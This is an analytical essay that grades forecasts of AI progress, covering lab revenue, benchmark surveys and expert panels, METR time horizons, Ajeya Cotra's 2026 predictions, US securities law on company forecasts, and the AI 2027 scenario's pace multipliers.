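Most forecasters expected AI to have little effect on employment or economic output by now, and they have been right. They deserve only modest credit, because "not much will change this year" is usually a safe forecast. If one forecaster gives a 2% chance to a jump in unemployment and another gives 10%, their Brier scores for a year without a jump are 0.0004 and 0.01. Finding out which forecaster had better judgement would take many such years, or one year in which unemployment did jump.

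### Why revenue was the bigger surprise

These results are compatible partly because AI revenue is small relative to the world economy. The technology newsletter Exponential View, cited by You and Bye, estimates that generative AI as a whole brings in nearly $200 billion a year, or around a thousandth of the world economy. Revenue could be five times what forecasters expected and still be hard to see in economic growth figures.

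AI revenue is also concentrated. Almazora reports that two customers supplied nearly a quarter of Anthropic's revenue in 2025. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) gives the company's net revenue retention as about 900%, so existing customers were spending about nine times as much as a year earlier. A few thousand companies can multiply a lab's revenue by increasing their spending like this while most workplaces change little.

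The main explanation You and Bye give for the acceleration is that coding agents became good enough for much wider use in late 2025. Programmers can adopt these agents quickly and check much of their output by running the code. Other occupations may take longer, because their work is harder to check and often depends on other people.

The effect on output is smaller than the amount of use suggests. If AI assists with 5.7% of work tasks and cuts the time each takes by a quarter, it saves 1.4% of all working time. Some of that time goes into checking the AI's work or doing things of little value. Even if firms turned all of it into extra output, economists would struggle to distinguish a gain of that size over a couple of years from normal variation.

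Forecasters also had good historical reasons to expect revenue growth to slow. Epoch AI found no company that had gone from $10 billion to $100 billion in annual revenue within three years. But relying on that history led forecasters to expect a slowdown at AI companies too soon. Much the same caution worked in their forecasts for the wider economy, because large economies change slowly.

The slowdown may now have started. According to Nolan, Anthropic's revenue grew 144% in the second quarter of 2026 and 47% in the third, and price cuts and discounts reduced third-quarter revenue by about $600 million. Growth of 47% a quarter would still more than quadruple revenue in a year, and Anthropic's annualised revenue jumped again in October. OpenAI's annualised revenue was flat in the autumn. Forecasters who respond to two years of low forecasts by expecting revenue to quintuple every year could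 easily forecast too high.

### What changes when a lab is a listed company

Anthropic has been a listed company since November 2026, so US securities law treats its predictions differently from those of a private company. The law calls them forward-looking statements, which include revenue projections, plans, and expectations about future performance.

The Private Securities Litigation Reform Act of 1995 gives listed companies a "safe harbour" from private lawsuits over forward-looking statements. A company is protected if it identifies the statement as forward-looking and adds meaningful warnings about what could make the outcome different. It is also protected if the person suing can't prove it knew the statement was false. The regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission, can still bring its own case.

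The safe harbour covers only companies that already file regular public reports, and it excludes initial public offerings. It therefore didn't protect the predictions in Anthropic's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which was part of such an offering, although courts often give some weight to clear warnings in those filings too. OpenAI is still private, so it can't use the safe harbour either, but it can be liable for deceiving its investors.

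Under the Supreme Court's 2015 *Omnicare* decision, a sincere opinion in an offering document isn't false merely because it turns out to be wrong, but it can mislead if the company omits facts about its basis that a reasonable investor would need. If a lab published a 70% forecast and the event didn't happen, it would be in a good legal position if the forecast was sincere, but a much worse one if it had been planning for 30%, because a lawsuit could expose its internal documents. Listed labs therefore have a reason to publish the number they actually use.

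The law also gives companies a reason to keep their forecasts vague. Courts usually treat vague optimism as something no sensible investor would rely on, so a prediction of "far more dramatic progress" carries little legal risk. A prediction that Claude will lead 80% of Anthropic's research by a certain date carries more risk. Company lawyers are likely to prefer the vague prediction, which nobody can check against outcomes.

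Legal warnings are a poor guide to what a company expects. Ehsan (2026) noted in *Anthropic Says Its Revenue Run Rate Jumped* that Anthropic's filing warned its growth might slow sharply. Lawyers would probably have wanted that warning whether the company thought a slowdown was 5% or 60% likely, so an evaluator shouldn't count it as a successful forecast if growth does slow.

Listing gives outsiders more to check, because Anthropic now has to publish quarterly results and have its annual accounts audited. Regulation FD also restricts companies from sharing important information privately with selected investors or analysts, unless the recipients agree to keep it confidential. No rule requires Anthropic to publish forecasts, but if it gives market analysts a revenue projection, it generally has to give everyone else the same number.

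## What outside panels and surveys predicted for 2025 and 2026

Outside forecasters greatly underestimated AI companies' 2025 revenue, but many of them came close on what the models could do. Independent forecasts of capabilities go back several years and, unlike most statements by lab leaders, include numbers, dates and resolution criteria. When these forecasts were wrong, it was usually because models improved faster than expected.

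### Early benchmark forecasts

In 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, commissioned forecasters on the platform Hypermind to predict AI benchmark scores. One of the benchmarks was MATH, a set of high-school competition problems on which the best model then scored about 7%. The forecasters expected about 13% by June 2022. The actual score was 50%, roughly what they had predicted for 2025.

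Steinhardt registered personal forecasts for June 2023 and later compared them with those of several groups. By Steinhardt's assessment, Metaculus users did best, narrowly ahead of Steinhardt, and both were well calibrated. AI experts from a 2022 tournament came next, then superforecasters from the same tournament, and Hypermind's forecasters came last. The comparison covered only two benchmarks, MATH and MMLU (a collection of multiple-choice exams), so it is weak evidence about anyone's calibration.

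Metaculus users had also underestimated benchmark progress in an earlier tournament. In *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*, Prieto (2023) reviewed 111 questions that the funder Open Philanthropy had commissioned in 2019, with cash prizes for accurate forecasts. By June 2023, 69 of the questions had clear answers, and benchmark scores had generally risen faster than forecast.

The Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament brought together 169 superforecasters and experts on threats to humanity. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities that each group assigned to the AI progress that later occurred.

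| Result | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

The experts gave each result two to four times the probability the superforecasters did, but they still thought all four were unlikely. Across all 38 questions with known answers, which also covered climate technology and weapons, the two groups were about equally accurate. Individual forecasters from both groups did no better than a formula that extended the current trend. Taking the median of everyone's answers improved accuracy considerably, but there was no evidence that the median beat the formula.

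### The 2025 survey

The survey that produced the $16 billion revenue forecast also covered capabilities. AI Digest, a website about AI progress, opened it in December 2024, and 421 people answered. Most had found it through X or the site's newsletter. Epoch AI reports that 73% said they had some professional or academic experience in AI, usually five years or less. Half expected that by 2030 machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people. The respondents were therefore enthusiasts with high expectations, quite unlike the public or AI researchers in general.

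Outside forecasters predicted what the best scores on five benchmarks would be at the end of 2025. Some also gave a range they thought had an 80% chance of containing the result.

| Benchmark | Score at the start | Median forecast | Result | Share of 80% ranges that contained the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% | 77% |
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research tasks) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 87% |
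| SWE-Bench Verified (fixing real software) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% | 87% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 86% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% | 70% |

(On RE-Bench, 0 is the performance of the starting code and 1 is that of a human expert's solution.)

These forecasts were good for a year in which scores changed so much. On average, 81% of the ranges contained the result, very close to the intended 80%, but for revenue only 58% did.

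The FrontierMath forecast was partly lucky. About a week after the survey opened, OpenAI announced that its o3 model had scored 24%, up from the previous best of 2%. About a third of the respondents had already answered, and their median was around 30 percentage points too low. *How 2025 AI Forecasts Fared So Far* notes that o3 passed that median before 2025 began. Those who answered after the announcement were about 10 points too high. The two errors largely cancelled out in the combined median of 40%.

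The starting figure of 24% was also doubtful. It came from OpenAI's own test, while Epoch AI, whose results decided the forecasting question, measured o3 at about 19%. Measured from Epoch's figure, forecasters who thought they were predicting a rise of 16 points were predicting a rise of about 21.

The survey's clearest miss was on Cybench. Ajeya Cotra, who came third in the survey, notes on the blog Planned Obsolescence that Anthropic's model solved 32 of the 39 tasks it attempted. The median forecast was equivalent to 24 of 39. Epoch AI identified two likely reasons from the few dozen written explanations. Some respondents stressed how hard the tasks were instead of extending the trend in scores. Others expected labs to avoid publishing high scores, because evidence that a model was good at hacking would bring more scrutiny, but Anthropic published one anyway. The gap of eight tasks is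 too large to be noise, but it reflects misjudgements about both the models and what companies would disclose.

The OSWorld forecast first looked like a success because Epoch AI's analysis originally gave the result as 66.3%. Epoch AI later corrected the result to 72.6%, which doubled the forecast's error from 6.3 to 12.6 percentage points. Scores from different months also aren't strictly comparable, because an update in July 2025 changed most of the benchmark's tasks, and about a tenth of the tasks use live data from the web.

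On the log-odds scale, the forecasts were too low by 0.57 for OSWorld and by 1.03 for Cybench, and too high by 0.55 for SWE-Bench. The respondents therefore had only a slight overall tendency to underestimate progress on benchmarks.

Respondents did worse on the risk questions, about whether OpenAI would raise its own ratings of how dangerous its models were. The median respondent gave a 60% chance of a higher rating for cybersecurity, 65% for autonomy and 30% for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. All three ratings rose, so the average Brier score was 0.26, slightly worse than answering 50% every time. OpenAI dropped a fourth category, persuasion, so it could not be scored.

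Respondents also expected 2% of Americans to name technology as the country's most important problem, but only 0.6% did. People who think about AI a lot may overestimate how much others think about it.

### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

The Forecasting Research Institute built its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, or LEAP, to represent expert opinion, which a panel of volunteers from a newsletter can't do. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes its first three monthly surveys, which began in June 2025. The panel then had 339 experts: 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry, 68 economists and 119 policy specialists. The institute put the same questions to 60 superforecasters and 1,400 members of the public.

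Employees of the top AI labs made up 18% of the people invited but 8% of those who answered. People with ties to effective altruism, a movement that has long worried about AI, made up 14% of those invited and 28% of those who answered. The institute weighted the answers to correct for both imbalances, which made little difference to the results.

For most numerical questions, panellists give a median, a 25th percentile and a 75th percentile. When asked what share of American working hours AI would assist in 2030, the median expert gave a median of 18% and a 25th percentile of 9%, which implies a 75% chance that the share would be at least 9%. For questions that resolve soon, the institute pays panellists for accuracy, using proper scoring rules.

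The percentiles make it possible to distinguish uncertainty from disagreement. If every panellist gave the same wide range, the panel would be uncertain but unanimous. If each gave a different narrow range, they would be confident and divided. On LEAP each accounts for about half of the total variation. A single median therefore hides a lot. A quarter of the experts, for example, gave at least an 81% chance that AI would solve or help substantially with a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040, while another quarter gave less than 30%. (These are seven famous mathematics problems, each with a prize of a million dollars.)

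The experts' forecasts for mathematics were much too low. Their median forecast for FrontierMath at the end of 2030 was 75%, and the public's was 50%. Models reached 94% in September 2026. Todd, who joined the panel in August 2025 and was more optimistic than most of its members, forecast 32% for the end of 2026. AI Digest's respondents, who were self-selected enthusiasts, were far more accurate on this question than the carefully chosen expert panel. About eight months before Todd made his forecast, they had predicted 40% for the end of 2025.

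The result was similar for hard programming problems. In a survey that closed on 20 December 2025, the median expert predicted that the best model would score 14% on the hard section of LiveCodeBench Pro in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 had reached 33% by the time the institute published the results. But a reader pointed out that this section had only 15 problems. GPT-5.2 had solved five, while four earlier models had each solved one, for a total of three different problems. The jump in the score exaggerates the progress, because GPT-5.2 added two problems to those AI could already solve.

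A poor starting figure probably disguised the real mistake in the panel's forecast of AI use at work (4%, against an outcome of 5.7%). The institute had shown panellists a starting value of 2%, which a later version of the underlying research raised to about 4%. If they were predicting that use would double, they overestimated its growth, since going from 4.1% to 5.7% is a rise of only 40%. (The revised starting value is itself uncertain, with a range of 1.6% to 6.6%.)

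In some LEAP questions, panellists predict the panel's own future opinions, such as whether the average member will say in 2030 that AI progress has been slow, moderate or rapid. The average expert gave 23% to "rapid", the scenario closest to what lab leaders expect, and 28% to "slow". *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey* objects that a person's forecast of the panel's verdict can differ from their forecast of AI progress, and that many respondents probably missed the distinction. For example, someone who expects rapid progress but thinks the other panellists will be slow to admit it should give "rapid" a low probability, which readers would mistake for scepticism about AI. The institute corrected its description of the question but said that its main findings still stood.

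### What a time horizon measures

Benchmarks capped at 100% are poor subjects for long-range forecasts because models soon approach the limit. Kwa and colleagues (2025) at METR introduced the time horizon, which expresses AI abilities in units of human working time and has no maximum.

METR first pays skilled people to complete software, machine-learning and cybersecurity tasks, and records how long they take. It then has an AI agent attempt each task several times and fits a curve for the chance of success on a task that takes people time t:

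P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^k)

Here h is the 50% time horizon, because the formula gives one half when t equals h. The constant k determines how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. The 80% horizon, where the formula gives 0.8, is h × 4^(−1/k). If h is 16 hours and k is 0.86, the 80% horizon is about 3.2 hours. The same model would complete about 12% of tasks that take people 160 hours.

The horizon describes how difficult a task is, not how long the AI works on it, since agents are usually several times faster than people on tasks they can do. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives other reasons for caution. The human times come from people new to the project, as a freelancer would be, so someone who already knew the code would be quicker. The tasks are also tidier than most jobs, with clear instructions and automatic scoring.

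The difficulty of a task for an AI also doesn't rise evenly with the time it takes a human. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed the results of 26 models on 228 tasks and found that tasks that take humans 2 minutes and 30 minutes were almost equally hard for the models. A model whose horizon grows from 3 minutes to 30 has therefore improved much less than one whose horizon grows from 30 minutes to five hours, although both increases are tenfold. Part of the rapid growth from four minutes in March 2024 probably took little improvement for this reason. This doesn't explain the later growth from an hour and a half to 12 hours, because difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time in that range.

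### Three hours by the end of 2026

Between 20 April and 11 May 2026, LEAP's panellists predicted the longest 80% horizon that any model would reach by the end of the year. The best published figure when the survey opened was 1.5 hours. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* gives median forecasts of 3.4 hours for experts, 3.5 for superforecasters and 3 for the public. On 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview.

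Todd says models reached three hours in April, presumably going by the model's date rather than METR's. That result passed the public's median but fell slightly short of the experts' and superforecasters' medians. Stronger models released since then have almost certainly passed those too.

All three groups seem to have extended an old trend from an out-of-date starting point. Growth from 1.5 hours to 3.4 in the 255 days from 20 April to the end of the year matches the long-run rate of one doubling every seven months. At the more recent rate of one doubling every four months, the forecast would have been 6.4 hours. Todd's own forecast was 6 hours, with a range of about 5 to 9, and it looks likely to be close.

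The experts expected growth to slow sharply in later years. Their median date for an 80% horizon of eight hours was 2030, although the horizon would reach eight hours by September 2027 even if it doubled only every seven months. The superforecasters predicted 2028 and the public 2037. The experts may have expected tasks that take a full working day to need abilities that shorter tasks don't, but there was no sign of that in the trend.

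### Cotra's forecasts for 2026

Cotra's main forecast, published in mid-January 2026, was that the longest 50% time horizon METR reported by the end of the year would be 24 hours, with a 20% chance of less than 15 hours and a 20% chance of more than about 40. At the time, Claude Opus 4.5 held the record at 4 hours and 49 minutes.

The forecast was a reasonable extension of the data. That month, METR (2026) estimated that horizons had been doubling every 196 days, which would put them at about 20 hours by the end of the year. An earlier version of METR's tasks gave a doubling time of 165 days since 2023, which would put them at 26 hours. Doubling every four months would have given 47 hours.

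Less than two months later, Cotra, who had by then joined METR, wrote on Planned Obsolescence that the forecast already seemed much too low. METR had estimated a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, released ten weeks after Opus 4.5. The 95% confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, so the estimate alone was weak evidence. Cotra gave more weight to the results on individual tasks. The model had solved 14 of the 19 tasks that METR thought would take a person more than eight hours at least once each. Cotra's new forecast was a horizon of over 100 hours.

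Cotra also doubted that the measure would still make sense at that length. One person has to do a one-hour debugging job alone, because every step depends on the last. A project that would take one person a month usually splits into parts that several people can do at once. If an AI can reliably complete 80-hour pieces of work, and other AIs can divide a large project into such pieces, the first AI's horizon might suddenly become very long. Cotra didn't expect this to work fully, since dividing up a six-month project well might take two months.

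METR had trouble measuring such long horizons. In a notice of 8 May, it warned that figures above 16 hours were unreliable. A month later, after giving Claude Mythos 5 a set of 38 very hard tasks, METR (2026) could not put an upper limit on what the model could do, but judged it roughly on trend. Kinniment and colleagues published METR's next update in November, with longer and more open-ended tasks.

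Cotra's January forecast of 24 hours was almost certainly too low. One Claude model had a horizon of at least 16 hours in the spring. From there, the figure would reach about 40 hours by the end of December even if it doubled only every 196 days, and about 70 hours if it doubled every four months. Both are below Cotra's March forecast, which may therefore have been an overcorrection, though the measurements may never be precise enough to tell.

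In the January post, Cotra also made ten predictions about particular tasks. She gave AI about an 80% chance of being able to do each of five easier tasks by the end of the year, and about a 20% chance for each of five harder ones. Planned Obsolescence (2026) gives their status as of 13 August.

| Area | Easier task (80%) | Status | Harder task (20%) | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Playing games | Play *Pokémon* as well as a typical ten-year-old | Done | Match a top player at *Slay the Spire 2* | Not done |
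| Logistics | Organise a child's birthday party | Unclear | Organise a wedding for 100 guests | Not done |
| Video | Make a coherent four-minute video | Close | Make a short film that could pass for a festival entry | Not done |
| Designing games | Make a passable two-hour visual novel | Probably done | Make a game as good as a named classic | Not done |
| Mathematics | Solve the hardest problem at the 2026 Olympiad | Done | Write a publishable paper for a top journal | Disputed |

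It was unclear whether AI could write the mathematics paper alone. AI had proved new results of the required quality, but several people doubted that it could explain them well enough. Cotra counted the prediction as beaten "in spirit" and judged that, overall, milestones were arriving 30% to 50% faster than expected.

That estimate is rough because it comes from ten tasks with more than four months left to run, and Cotra relied heavily on two AI models to judge them, which disagreed about the birthday party. Cotra also pointed out that tasks which are easy to specify tend to be easier for AI. The final result could still match the stated probabilities exactly, if AI completes four of the five easier tasks and one of the harder ones, for an average Brier score of 0.16. The score would also be 0.16 if AI completed all five easier tasks and two harder ones, even though progress would have been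 faster than Cotra expected in both groups. A reader would therefore have to check the direction of the errors as well as the score.

Cotra's most dramatic forecast was a 10% chance that by the end of the year the leading lab could fire all its technical staff and lose less than a quarter of its speed. As of November, people still direct AI research, so this will very probably not happen.

### A famous mathematics problem by 2054

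The largest single error was in a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers. Their median estimate for when AI would solve a major open mathematics problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize Problems, was about 2054. In September 2026 OpenAI published a computer-checked solution to the Navier–Stokes problem that its AI agents had found. This took 21 months from the survey instead of the almost 30 years the researchers expected, a pace multiplier of about 17.

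Few others predicted it. Todd had given it a 7% chance by the end of 2027. Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, predicted it in July 2025, but the AI critic Gary Marcus called the idea "pure fantasy". The median LEAP expert's 60% chance by 2040 looks good by comparison, although it also covered cases in which AI only gave a mathematician substantial help.

Sarma and colleagues report that rewording a question in surveys of this kind can shift estimates of advanced AI's arrival by 10 to 15 years, which is about half the size of this error. A researcher whose median date was 2054 might also have given 2026 a chance of a few per cent. Even so, the researchers clearly misjudged how close the technology was.

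Researchers haven't always been so far off. In 2016, 352 of them predicted when AI would reach 32 milestones. *Through a Glass Darkly*, a 2023 article in the magazine *Asterisk*, concluded that their predictions had been "just right" overall. Errors in opposite directions can cancel in an average over 32 milestones. The 2054 estimate, by contrast, is a single forecast that attracts attention because the outcome was so surprising. A fair assessment of the 2024 survey would cover all its questions, including those on which AI has made slow progress.

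### Todd's ranking of the forecasters

In October 2026 Todd compared the main groups' forecasts over the previous 18 months. He concluded that superforecasters and the public had underestimated the pace of progress the most, AI experts had underestimated it less, and company leaders had slightly overestimated it. He estimated that developments the leaders predicted within six months usually took six to 18 months, a pace multiplier of between a third and one. Amodei's prediction about code is at the slow end of that range if measured by merged lines.

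Todd reported that three of his five formal forecasts had results within his ranges. The other two results, both on benchmarks, were far above his ranges. He also expected most of the economy to carry on as normal for a while, and it did.

His conclusion that most groups underestimated the pace of progress holds up after checking for early-settlement bias. That bias could affect several of his examples, because they concern the end of 2026 or later. But the dates for all four results from the 2022 tournament have passed, and those results support his conclusion. So does LEAP's forecast of AI use at work in 2025, at least for the level of use. The main exception is the AI Digest survey, whose respondents were about right on benchmarks.

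His verdict on company leaders is much less secure. Murphy and colleagues note that leaders have predicted human-level or superhuman AI between 2026 and 2029, and most of those dates are still to come. If these predictions fail, the leaders will look far more than slightly optimistic. For now, we can judge them mostly on their shorter-range, less ambitious claims.

The choice of questions probably also favours fast forecasts. FrontierMath, LiveCodeBench and METR's older tasks all have answers that a computer can check, and AI has improved fastest on such tasks because developers can train models on them directly. METR's November update included tasks that depend on judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff found none of the designs useful. Models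 also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. If the panels had forecast more abilities like these, they might have looked less pessimistic. The mathematics and coding results are also closely related, so they include fewer independent surprises than their number suggests.

Todd compared the panels' medians with the outcomes without using a scoring rule. Lab leaders seldom give medians, so he had to interpret what they said. This gives the leaders an advantage, because a vague remark can count as nearly right while a panel's forecast of 14% is plainly wrong. The comparison is good evidence that expert panels underestimated progress in mathematics and coding, but weaker evidence that lab leaders are better forecasters.

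### Why superforecasters lagged

Superforecasters have the best records on world events but have had poor results on AI. Lack of effort doesn't explain this, since the median superforecaster spent 90 minutes on LEAP's early surveys, twice as long as the median expert.

A better explanation is that the superforecasters are cautious about change in general. On most political questions, such as whether a government will fall this year, the best first guess is no change. In the 2022 tournament, a formula that always predicted no change beat the individual forecasters overall. The superforecasters expected less progress than the experts in both climate technology and AI, which was right for climate technology and wrong for AI. Their median forecast for the 2024 cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity was $4.50 a kilogram, the experts' was $3.50, and the actual cost was $7.50. They also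 expected about half as much carbon capture from the air as the experts did, and both groups' forecasts were far too high.

Caution made forecasts especially inaccurate because AI progress sped up in 2024. Todd says that in early 2025 he couldn't tell whether the faster trend would last, so he often forecast something halfway between it and the old one. A forecaster trained to expect unusual runs to end would lean further towards the old trend. Todd also admits he thought about benchmark scores in the wrong units. A rise from 2% to 4% is about as large in log-odds as one from 10% to 20%, so a model that has just gone from 2% to 4% may soon go from 10% to 20%. Someone who thinks in percentage points would expect it to go from 10% to only 12%.

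The gap between superforecasters and experts has since narrowed or reversed. Nine months after first asking about AI's impact on society by 2040, LEAP repeated the question, and superforecasters had raised their estimates about twice as much as experts had. By May 2026 they expected slightly longer time horizons for that year than the experts did, and their median date for AGI was 2047, against the experts' 2050. Todd's ranking therefore fits their older forecasts better than their current ones.

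Superforecasters' errors on benchmarks are also weak evidence about whether they are wrong about AI's long-term dangers. In the 2022 tournament, people's short-run accuracy was almost uncorrelated with their estimates of risk by 2100. In the AI Digest survey, people who expected human-level AI by 2030 predicted results on the research-related benchmarks no better than those who expected it later. Murphy and colleagues hope to use short-run accuracy to decide whose long-run forecasts to trust, but so far the accurate forecasters disagree with each other about as much as everyone else does.

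## Grading the AI 2027 scenario

The panels and surveys asked for one number at a time. A scenario combines many predictions in one story, so a grader has to decide which sentences are predictions, how to score the ones that have no numbers, and how to combine the results. Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) opened *AI 2027* to this kind of grading by making the story as concrete as they could and describing its goal as "predictive accuracy".

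In 2021, Daniel Kokotajlo wrote a scenario in which he correctly predicted $100 million training runs and American controls on chip exports. He left his job as a researcher at OpenAI in 2024 and founded the AI Futures Project to write a sequel, AI 2027, as co-author Scott Alexander recounts in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*. Another co-author, Eli Lifland, ranks first on RAND's forecasting platform.

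The story follows OpenBrain, a fictional company that leads the AI race. Its models become superhuman programmers in March 2027 and then speed up AI research so much that superintelligence arrives within the year. The story has two endings, one hopeful and one disastrous. Some predictions are exact, such as OpenBrain training its model Agent-1 with 4 × 10^27 operations, 200 times the scenario's figure for GPT-4. Others are descriptive, such as AI agents that are "impressive in theory" but unreliable in practice.

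### The most likely year and the median

AI 2027 sets its story in 2027 because its authors thought that was the single most likely year (the mode) for AGI to arrive. Their medians, the dates by which they thought AGI had a 50% chance of arriving, were later. Kokotajlo's had moved to 2028 by the time of publication.

The mode and median differ because AGI could arrive only a few years before the mode but decades after it. Suppose a forecaster gives AGI a 10% chance of arriving in 2026, 20% in 2027, 15% in 2028 and 12% in 2029, and spreads the remaining 43% thinly over later years. The mode is 2027, but the chance of arrival by the end of that year is only 30%, and the median is 2029.

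Writing a scenario one step at a time can make its timeline even faster. Suppose a milestone takes four steps, each most likely to last six months but averaging nine because some delays are long. The most likely lengths add up to 24 months, but the average total is 36. If each step follows a gamma distribution (a common lopsided curve), the most likely total is 33 months. Kokotajlo and colleagues wrote their scenario one period at a time, so some of its intermediate dates may be too early.

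Events can fall behind a scenario's timeline even if its authors judged the odds correctly. Lifland's median forecast for a superhuman coder was 2030, about five years after AI 2027 came out, while in the scenario one arrives 23 months after publication. Progress at about 0.4 times the scenario's average pace would therefore match Lifland's median.

### From predictions to a pace

*Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) compares the scenario with events up to the end of 2025. It gives each numerical prediction a pace multiplier, where 1 means progress was on schedule and 0.5 means it was half as fast as predicted.

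OpenAI's valuation is a simple example. It was $300 billion when the scenario came out in early April 2025. In the scenario, the leading company reaches $500 billion in June, about two and a half months later. OpenAI reached that valuation in October, after six months. Dividing 2.5 by 6 gives a pace of 0.42 times the scenario's. Lifland later gave the official figure as 44% in a discussion on the blog Second Thoughts.

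When a prediction gives a level for a fixed date, the grader can calculate the multiplier by dividing the actual gain by the predicted gain. AI 2027 predicted that scores on SWE-Bench Verified would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, a gain of 13 points. The best score was 74.5%, a gain of 2.5 points, so the multiplier is about 0.2.

Lifland and Kokotajlo combined the multipliers in two ways. The individual predictions had a mean multiplier of 75% and a median of 84%. Grouping the predictions into categories and then combining the categories gave 58% to 66%. They preferred the second method and reported a headline figure of roughly 65%.

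*Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* explains in a footnote that the totals differ because seven of the 15 predictions were about computing power, which was mostly on schedule. In an invented example, seven compute predictions have multipliers of 0.9, and four other categories have two predictions each, all at 0.5. The average over predictions is (7 × 0.9 + 8 × 0.5) / 15 = 0.69. The average over categories is (0.9 + 4 × 0.5) / 5 = 0.58.

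Averaging by category seems better because the seven compute predictions are closely related, but it gives one badly measured quantity as much weight as all seven together. This matters a lot for the slowest result.

### The fastest and slowest results

| Measure | Scenario | Outcome | Pace multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leading company's annualised revenue, September 2026 | $38bn | About $65bn | About 1.6 |
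| Leading company's annualised revenue, end of 2025 | $18bn | About $20bn | About 1.2 |
| 80% time horizon, end of 2025 | Depends on the curve used | Depends on the curve used | 1.04 or 0.66 |
| $500bn valuation | June 2025 | October 2025 | 0.44 |
| SWE-Bench Verified, mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% | About 0.2 |
| AI's speed-up of AI research, end of 2025 | Not directly measurable | Not directly measurable | 0.17 |

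Revenue was furthest ahead of the scenario. Todd compared the scenario's $38 billion for September 2026 with the $65 billion Anthropic had reached by the end of July. The scenario had revenue growing 2.1-fold from the end of 2025, while the leading company's revenue grew at least 3.25-fold. The ratio of the logarithms, ln 3.25 / ln 2.1, gives a multiplier of about 1.6.

Anthropic's looser accounting doesn't explain the result, since You and Bye put OpenAI's annualised revenue above $40 billion in August.

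The slowest measure was "uplift", meaning how much AI speeds up AI research. The blog Second Thoughts argued that uplift was the most important part of the forecast, because later events in the scenario depend on AI accelerating its own development. It noted that the headline figure of 65% mostly reflected other things, such as benchmarks and data centres.

Kokotajlo replied that the 17% was harsh, because it came mainly from a revised estimate of where uplift had started. As an invented example, suppose the authors had assumed a speed-up of 1.10 in early 2025, rising to 1.28 by the end of the year, and later concluded that it had actually risen from 1.00 to 1.13. Uplift would have gained 0.03 of the predicted 0.18 (17%) measured from the assumed start, but 0.13 (72%) measured from the revised one. Lifland described the pace in his reply as "17% slower", which would be a multiplier of 0.83,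 so the graders were inconsistent about what the figure meant.

The reply is convincing about how fast the research speed-up grows, but the critic's point about its level still matters. A lab that starts with a smaller speed-up gets less extra research done, which delays the later events even if the speed-up grows as quickly as expected.

### Later estimates

In July 2026, the AI 2027 team's preliminary estimate was that progress was running at 75% of the scenario's pace. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) put progress at roughly 70% to 90% of that pace, depending on the measures and the averaging method. At 75% of the scenario's pace, AI would automate coding in mid-2027, and at 60%, in early 2028.

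Some of the rise since February may come from changes to the set of predictions rather than faster progress. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* removed the mid-2025 benchmark predictions, including the very slow SWE-Bench result, and the late-2025 compute predictions. It also split uplift into public and internal versions. Dropping old predictions makes sense if the aim is to estimate the current pace, but it means the February and August totals aren't directly comparable.

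Their largest error in August was about public attention to AI. The survey they had chosen showed no increase, but they thought AI was plainly more prominent than a year earlier and wondered whether they should have chosen a different measure. They may be right, but people are unlikely to question a measure this closely when it supports the forecast.

For the newest estimate, in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated in November from METR's report on Anthropic that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. If so, AI-driven acceleration was five months ahead of the scenario. Three months earlier, even the most aggressive of their model's forecasts had given a speed-up that large by November less than a 4% chance. If METR's central estimate is right, that forecast gets a Brier score above 0.92, where 1 is the worst possible.

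The "five months" figure covers only this one measure and doesn't replace the 70% to 90%. But it makes the slow grades for uplift hard to trust, because a closely related quantity went from furthest behind to well ahead in three months. METR's report, which gave a wide range, was the main new evidence, so the change probably came as much from poor measurement in August as from faster research since then.

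The authors have also moved their own dates a good deal. According to the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo's median for AI that could replace a lab's software engineers moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. By August his median was November 2027 and Lifland's was January 2030. In November all of the authors expected a stronger system, able to replace a company's human researchers, to arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slowed down.

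### Grades for the story

Lifland and Kokotajlo graded the descriptive predictions for 2025 by quoting the scenario and commenting on each passage. They concluded that most were on pace. The last two rows of the table come from the August update.

| Prediction | Authors' verdict |
|---|---|
| AI personal assistants struggle to find users | Correct |
| Coding agents take instructions through Slack or Teams and work more independently | Right in spirit, but without much use of Slack or Teams |
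| Agents are useful but unreliable, and the best are expensive | Broadly accurate |
| Rivals are three to nine months behind the leader | Too long, with a real gap of zero to two months |
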